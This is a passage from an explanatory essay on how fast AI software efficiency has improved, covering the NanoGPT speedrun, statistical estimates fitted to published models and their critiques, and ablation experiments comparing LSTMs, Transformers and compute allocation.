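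Hernandez and Brown also give smaller reasons why their estimate may understate algorithmic progress. The designers of later models tuned them for final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly, and counting operations leaves out gains from shorter number formats and from keeping chips busier. Other factors may make the estimate too high. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks with heavy investment and well-known progress, so AI in general may have improved more slowly. They also counted only the final training run, which leaves out the compute for the automated search that helped produce EfficientNet's structure.

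### The NanoGPT speedrun

Measuring money or time instead of operations can give a very different rate of progress. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training an image model to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The operations needed had fallen only tenfold in four years. Newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and code that used the chips better all helped lower the cost.

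The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, removes the effects of newer chips and lower prices by keeping the hardware the same. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), every contestant uses eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 45 minutes.

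| Date | Record time | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | 3.8× |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15× |
| October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| By late October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds (Brunborg's run) | 403× |

Contestants gained time from better learning methods, from shorter number formats and from code tuned to the chip. The histories kept by Jordan and by Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, include examples of each:

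| Type | Change | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Better learning rate, new way of encoding word order | 45 → 31.4 min |
| Learning method | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 min |
| Learning method | Extra table for pairs of adjacent tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 s |
| Number format | 16-bit intermediate results | 8.2 → 7.8 min |
| Number format | 8-bit arithmetic in one part of the model | 79.7 → 79.2 s |
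| Code | Sharing Muon's calculations among the GPUs | 15.2 → 13.1 min |
| Code | New version of the PyTorch programming library | 13.1 → 12.0 min |

Learning methods probably contributed most of the early gains. By February 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, and took a fifteenth of the original time, so the time per token had barely changed. Code mattered more later in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for sixteen changes that together saved 28 seconds. About 18.5 seconds came from learning methods, half a second from a shorter number format and 9 seconds from engineering.

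Many changes don't fit neatly into one type. Muon, for example, is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch of text. It evens out each adjustment so that no direction dominates. Jordan estimates that this makes training about 1.5 times more data-efficient. Muon is a learning method, but the exact calculation would have been too slow to be useful, so its developers replaced it with five rounds of 16-bit matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

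METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors account for the 31-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of it came from directly applying published techniques. Karpathy's baseline was well behind the best methods of 2024, whereas AlexNet was the best system of its day. The 31-fold gain took 22 months, a doubling every four and a half months, but much of it came from catching up with existing methods.

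### From 39.9 to 6.7 seconds

Two large improvements in 2026 together made training about ten times faster. The first cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. It combined a new optimizer, more 8-bit arithmetic, a smaller network, a large table of token sequences and a faster way of sending work to the GPUs, so the gain can't be assigned to one type of change. Brunborg then reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a sixfold speedup, which was slightly more than the combined speedup from all earlier records since the start of 2025.

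Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle ordinary processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps with text that is too rare for a small model to memorize. The test sample includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. But most of the gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

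Brunborg calls the run a world record, but that doesn't establish that the organizers accepted it. Under the rules published in 2025, contestants must not change the underlying streams of training and test tokens. Jordan treated a 2.77-minute run from January 2025 as outside the rules because it split the text into tokens differently, although it was faster than the official record. Brunborg's table draws on about 50 times as many tokens as the record runs of early 2025 used for training. The sixfold speedup comes from a better method if the table counts as part of the model, but much of it comes from using more text if the table counts as extra training data.

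The run also makes the target a less reliable measure of a model's ability. A loss of 3.28 originally indicated a model about as good as the small GPT-2. A model that reaches it partly by looking up phrases in a table may be worse than GPT-2 at tasks where the table doesn't help, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell.

Less dramatic entries also fit the method to the test. One record matched a software limit to the number of documents typical of this collection of web text, and another excluded impossible continuations of a token during the final test. Random variation between runs is another problem. Contestants who change the learning method must show statistically that their average loss meets the target, but those who change only the code don't have to. A later version of *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that four records from 2025 probably had a loss of 3.281, which narrowly missed the target.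 The organizers upheld them because the likely cause was a change Jordan himself had made. In July tests by METR (2026), two older AI agents' apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

The measured time also depends on the rules. In 2025 it excluded about 7 minutes spent preparing the code for the GPUs, three times as long as the training itself. When the organizers banned a setting that required 25 minutes of this untimed preparation, the record run slowed by about 3 seconds.

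### Larger models

The speedrun's model has 124 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and developers train far larger ones. Jordan tested whether the gains carry over by training a model twelve times as large with the methods of October 2024. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The methods therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas they had made training the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster.

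A second speedrun uses a model with 350 million parameters. Karpathy's baseline took 5.8 hours, and Jordan's first entry, which scaled up the methods from the small speedrun, took 29.3 minutes. This was a 12-fold gain, compared with 15-fold for the small speedrun at the time. Most of the improvement carried over in both tests, but both models were much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Some methods carry over to larger models better than others. Developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large models. Jordan expects some other speedrun techniques not to work at scale, including a limit on how extreme the model's scores for possible next tokens can be. A record-setting entry for the 350-million-parameter model removed the 8-bit output layer that had helped the small model. Small runs can identify useful methods, but their gains may grow or shrink with training compute.

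### Seconds, operations and dollars

The speedrun measures time on a fixed machine, so its results include software gains that a count of operations would miss. METR cites two analyses of progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. Parker Whitfill's analysis puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would come from performing operations faster, through shorter number formats and code that moves data more efficiently. By these estimates, the reduction in operations accounts for only about half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale.

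Comparisons in dollars also include the effect of cheaper computing. According to a passage posted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's 2019 training run for the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and in January 2026 a run on eight H100s achieved a better score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, so the decline reflects seven years of changes in chips and rental prices as well as software.

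## Statistical estimates from published AI models

Most of the quoted rates of AI software progress come from statistical studies of results that developers have published. Researchers collect the release date, training compute and test score of many models, then fit a formula that estimates how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. This is cheaper than retraining a leading model to see how much compute an older method would need, which few people can afford.

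Software and compute grew together in AI, as they did in chess and weather forecasting, so the formula has to separate their effects. AI researchers have a better chance of separating them than researchers in those fields, because developers release small and large models in the same year and scaling laws suggest how performance should depend on compute.

### Image recognition

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted such a formula to about a hundred image recognition models. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, runs from 4 to 25 months. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they used the Shapley rule to attribute about 45% of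 the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

They fitted a formula to all the models because estimates based on a single target score depend heavily on the score chosen. In their data, the compute needed to label 60% of photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For a target of 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88%, about the level of the best models of the time, every 0.67 months. The last figure would mean that the compute needed fell about 250,000-fold a year, which is implausible.

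### A scaling law with dates

The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers published between 2012 and 2023, and tested 25 of the models themselves. The models had to predict words in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 models had all the information the formula needed, and the main analysis left out about 50 of these by using at most three from any one paper.

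Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that separates the size of a model from the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The second term is the error due to the model being too small, and the third is the error due to having too little data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. To allow for software progress, they let both errors shrink steadily with the date:

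L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. After one year, a model performs as if it had e^(a/α) times as many parameters and e^(b/β) times as much data. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^(a/α + b/β) a year, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

ln 2 / (a/α + b/β) years.

In the first version of the paper, the estimates were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. These give a/α + b/β = 0.96, so effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the halving time is 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data, the median halving time was 8.4 months.

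Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero, so these estimates don't reliably separate gains from using data better from gains from using parameters better. In resamples where one is high, the other is low, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. The estimates themselves attribute nearly all the progress to data and almost none to parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Ho, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters instead.

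### Choosing a formula

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one AI model at a time, fitting each variant to the rest and predicting the missing result. Some variants let each collection of text have its own rate of progress, and others let the exponents α and β change over time. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the missing results. Variants with changing exponents did almost as well, at 88–91%.

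That near tie matters because the two kinds of formula describe different kinds of progress, and the data could not show which was right. In the preferred variant, a year of software progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large models, while with changing exponents the gain depends on scale.

The Transformer estimate illustrates the problem. Ho and colleagues added a term to the formula to lower a Transformer's loss by a fixed percentage, and found a compute-equivalent gain of 8.4× at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6× at 10^25, so the advantage barely grows over a thousandfold increase in compute. In the direct experiments on the Transformer and the LSTM, the advantage roughly quadrupled over a thirtyfold increase, though at far smaller scales.

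### How the interval widened

When Ho and colleagues published the paper at the NeurIPS conference, their main estimate was still a halving about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold reduction a year, but the interval around it was much wider.

| Halving time in months | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |
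| Abstract | About 8 (5–14) | About 8 (2–22) |

Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data. Judging by the table, it may also be wider because it covers all the formulas together, while the interval in the first abstract covered only the preferred one. The first version already had a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months when it combined its ten best formulas. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because nobody knows which formula is right. It corresponds to yearly gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues doubted the fastest of these rates but reported them for transparency.

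Other checks gave results near the center of the range. Adjusting for differences in how models split text into tokens gave a halving time of 8.0 months. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for later models that matched three earlier ones with less compute. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. As in image recognition, the estimate varied with the target, here by a factor of 2.5.

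Later models could also read longer passages in the tests before predicting the next word, which makes prediction easier. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting yearly reduction in loss was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They regard the ability to handle longer passages as partly an algorithmic improvement.

### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

People often cite the study for a total software gain of 22,000-fold. The data begin in 2012, but this figure covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. At one halving every 7.5 months, nine years contain 14.4 halvings, which give a gain of about 22,000-fold. Starting in 2012 would raise the total to about 200,000-fold, and rounding the halving time to eight months would lower the nine-year total to about 12,000-fold.

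Differences in the rate compound over nine years, so the total gain ranges from 28-fold at the slow end of the interval (one halving every 22.5 months) to about 10^19-fold at the fast end.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, because researchers in 2014 did not train language models with huge amounts of compute. The extrapolation also assumes that all the gains apply at every scale. Some old tricks probably stopped helping as models grew, and some new ones may do little for small models. The study therefore provides no good evidence that a tiny model trained with 2023 methods could match a large older one.

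### Fast software progress, but a larger share for compute

Ho and colleagues found that software improved much faster than Moore's law, but that more compute and data produced most of the gains, because compute grew even faster than software improved. They assumed that training compute doubled every six months and estimated that it had grown roughly a million-fold since 2014. Software contributed a further factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

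Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley rule to divide the improvement in prediction between particular pairs of models:

| Models compared | More parameters and data | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) and Gopher (2021) | 79% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) and Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

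Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The lowest share for software comes from a one-year comparison in which developers scaled up rapidly. If software improves 2.8-fold in a year while a developer uses a hundred times as much compute, software supplies only 18% of the growth in effective compute, even though it is improving as fast as before. So a falling share is not evidence that software progress slowed. When Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed at different dates, they found slightly faster progress in the later years, but they had too little data to detect anything except a large change.

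Most of the growth in compute came from buying more chips and running them for longer, so the 60–95% is also not the share due to better hardware. The shares in the table come from a single set of fitted values, and Ho and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

### When better developers use more compute

The formula assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe. If developers with better software tend to train with more or less compute than others, the estimated effect of compute will be wrong, and so will the estimate of software progress.

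Suppose there are only two developers, and software quality doubles every year at both. Developer A's software is always twice as good as B's. A model's score rises by one point for each doubling of its effective compute, which here is compute multiplied by software quality. The table shows what happens if A uses four times as much compute as B, or a quarter as much.

| Model | Software quality | Compute (A uses more) | Score | Compute (A uses less) | Score |
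|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A, year 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B, year 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 5 |

An analyst sees the dates, compute and scores but not the software quality. If A uses more compute, the two models with a compute of 4 are a year apart but both score 3, so software appears not to have improved. A formula that adds 1.5 points for each doubling of compute and ignores the date fits all four models exactly.

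If A uses less compute, the score at 4 units of compute rises from 2 to 4 in a year. Within each year, four times the compute adds only one point, so a two-point gain looks like the effect of 16 times the compute. The formula again fits perfectly, but it now gives a 16-fold software gain per year, when the true gain is twofold in both cases.

Either pattern could occur. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with much better algorithms can lead the market without scaling up as far as its rivals. To test the size of the bias, he simulated results using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much software quality varies between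 developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.04, but other researchers found a value of about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method fixed and varied the amount of data. Since the rate of progress in using data is b/β, Whitfill calculated that the true rate might be about nine times lower on a logarithmic scale. A software gain of about 2.5-fold a year would then become 1.1-fold, and the halving time would go from months to years.

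Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the exponents are less directly comparable than they look. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula sets E, the unavoidable loss, to zero, so its exponents describe the whole loss. If the removable part is a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 for that part looks like 0.037 for the total. Ho and colleagues did not think this explained the gap, because they got similar exponents when they added an unavoidable loss to the formula, but they say they could not estimate the unavoidable loss well from their data. They think the gap arises because most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell a large exponent from a small one.

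In Epoch AI's review, Ho concedes that the assumption of equal software quality is clearly false and calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, because studies using different methods all find rates of that size. He also cites the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, which scores much higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, implying a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Whitfill also found an error in the code for the 2024 study, but correcting it changed the results very little.

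The agreement between the studies is less reassuring because they share a weakness. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, so Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train. The surest remedy is an experiment that deliberately varies the method or the compute.

### Newer estimates

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve mathematics problems, and developers don't usually publish it for their latest models. Newer studies instead use benchmarks, which are tests of ability. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, after which the best models score close to 100%.

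*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gave each of 179 models a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method resembles chess ratings, which can compare players who have never played each other if they have opponents in common.

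They then assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the software. To find k, they compared large and small models within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families from Meta, since the models in each family share the same methods and data. This avoids much of the bias that Whitfill described, because software quality does not vary within a family. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

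A weakness of this design is that k depends on only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means that compute helps less, so more of the improvement must have come from better software. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

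The central estimate is that software alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so software would account for slightly over half of their improvement.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also compared models within families, but measured ability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. They found that the logarithm of the horizon rises with the logarithm of training compute at about the same rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They call that rate the slope, and in their framework

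growth in horizon = slope × (growth in compute + growth in software)

with all growth measured in logarithms. The growth in software is whatever remains after accounting for compute, and they put it at about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI lists the estimate as 3-fold, with an interval of 2- to 40-fold. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models, although adjusting for the amount of training data removed some of that effect.

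*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of these estimates. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through those records. The data cover 2023 to 2025.

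The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, with individual levels ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's weighted average, which favored the levels he trusted most, was nearly 60-fold. His overall judgment, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold algorithmic progress a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

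| Study | Measure of ability | Yearly reduction in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) | 2–200× (around his judgment of 20×) |
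| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment from several studies | 10× | 2–50× |

The intervals overlap so much that the studies don't contradict one another. The studies also share data. Two of them rely on the Llama 3.1 family, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, so the six estimates provide much less evidence than six independent measurements would.

### Too few models and uncertain compute

With so few models, a single pair can determine the result. xAI released Grok 4 about a month before GPT-5, which performed similarly but used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a line through these two models implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. The gap in compute came from differences in how the two companies trained their models, not from a fivefold improvement in the world's AI software that month.

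Scher's 30,000-fold figure has a similar origin. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach 45 points, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too, with what he thinks was much less compute. One commenter objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had distorted the whole study, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models drove the results.

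Developers of leading models seldom disclose their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. Errors especially distort a method based on records, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to look like a record. An early version of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200-fold a year, largely because of mistaken figures for a couple of models. Scher also left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good compute estimate. It may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made the trend line less steep. The method also cannot detect negative progress, because the record for least compute can only fall.

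### Distilled models and training for the test

Distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, look unusually efficient because their training compute is usually counted without the larger model's. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the compute. Comparing those two compute figures would suggest a 33-fold software gain, but DistilBERT took slightly more compute than the original if the original's training is included in its total.

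Distilled models are hard to remove from the data because companies often don't say which ones they are. Even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one. Many developers also train on text written by other models, which raises the same problem. When Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled, their estimate changed only from 5-fold to 6-fold a year. This is some evidence that distillation doesn't explain most of the measured progress, but they couldn't exclude models whose developers hadn't disclosed distillation.

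Scores can also rise faster than general ability because developers choose training data that resemble popular tests, and some test questions end up in the training data by accident. Scher's index also favors newer models because it includes tasks that require software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. A 2023 model may need a huge amount of compute to match a modern score on these tasks, but the gap would be much smaller on tests from that time.

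### Compute that the studies leave out

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then use post-training to improve its behavior and reasoning. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. In studies based on benchmarks, the scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures generally exclude the compute it used. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data, with some exceptions, including Grok 4. If he is right, the omission hardly matters for most of those models. The error could be larger for newer reasoning models, and companies publish too little for anyone to correct it.

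Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. At that rate, training compute would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model wrote so much more text while reasoning that it cost more to run, despite being smaller. Before extra training in following instructions and reasoning, the two models were about equally capable. Some of the compute apparently saved in training was therefore used at inference instead.

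### Catching up and moving ahead

Part of the disagreement is about what the rate should measure. Scher distinguishes between catching up, which is how quickly others can reproduce what the best model does using less compute, and advancing the frontier, which is how much more ability a developer could get from its largest training run if only the software improved.

Distillation therefore counts toward catching up but not toward advancing the frontier. Developers who are catching up also know that the goal is achievable, and they sometimes know how the first developer achieved it. Scher's 16-fold rate is an estimate of how fast developers catch up, and he warns against treating it as the rate of progress at the frontier.

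Nobody has measured the second rate directly, because it depends on how a model trained with old methods and far more compute would have performed. Studies that compare models within a family come closest, since they estimate how much extra compute would have helped, but they assume that a year's software progress is worth the same factor at every scale.

That assumption may explain why some of the rates look too high. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released in early 2019, although the two have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the difference came from better training data and from a few methods whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. Fitting a trend to published models cannot reliably separate those causes.

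## Training experiments that change one ingredient

If a researcher trains two models on the same data with the same compute and changes only the method, the method must have caused any difference between them. Such an experiment avoids Whitfill's objection to the statistical studies, and it can also show which improvements produced the gains. Because these experiments are expensive, researchers have mostly run them on small models and have to extrapolate to models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute.

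Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models. In small models, they could account for less than 100-fold of that gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with training compute.

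### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system, or replaces it with an older version, to measure what it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and retuned the learning rate. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

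| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
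| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement generally reported larger gains than later papers comparing several improvements. Results also depend on tuning. SGD did very badly with batches of more than 128 passages, and the gap narrowed to 1.67-fold only with smaller batches and settings that another team had recently recommended.

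The efficiency gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the rescaling, word-order encoding, SwiGLU and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplication also predicted a 21.7-fold gain for the modern Transformer over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An old component may do more harm in a modern model than in the one it was designed for, so testing it there can make its modern replacement look more valuable than it is.

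These small factors are uncertain. The 1.33-fold gain comes from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, that gain rose to 2.7-fold and the gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9-fold.

Other gains taken from the literature are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a small-scale total of 76-fold, which is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

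### When the lines are not parallel

An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. During training, the signal used to adjust its parameters fades as it travels back through every step. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token directly with all earlier ones. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that attention removed both limits, the fixed memory and the fading signal, so models could keep improving as they read longer passages. The Transformer also has a direct path that carries information past each layer, which allowed deeper models.

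Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters, and the largest had between 20 and 29 million. For each architecture, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 as the loss no model could remove, and fitted a scaling law to the remainder.

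| Architecture | Fitted removable loss | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) | 19% |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements that separate them give about the same factor of improvement at every scale tested. The LSTM's line is flatter, and the gap between it and the Transformers' lines widens as compute increases.

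To find the gain from one method to another, suppose the old method's removable loss is a · C^(−α) and the new one's is b · C^(−α′). The two reach the same loss when

a · C_old^(−α) = b · C_new^(−α′)

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by it gives the compute-equivalent gain. With C as the compute used by the old method,

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, so

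f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore raises the Transformer's advantage 1.9-fold. The formula can also use the Transformer's compute, which makes a surprisingly large difference:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the Transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.7× | 6.2× |
| 10^17 | 14× | 37× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 365× | 3,600× |

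In the last row, the middle column starts from an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a Transformer would need 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match. The right-hand column starts from a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match. Only the right-hand comparison gives totals of the size that Gundlach and colleagues report. The published exponents are rounded, which could change that column's ratio of 3,600 by a factor of about two.

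### Balancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling the model's size at fixed compute halves the data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase model size and data at similar rates.

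Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was correct, and used it to predict the loss under both recommendations:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's balance | Chinchilla's balance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
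| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7× |
| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7× |

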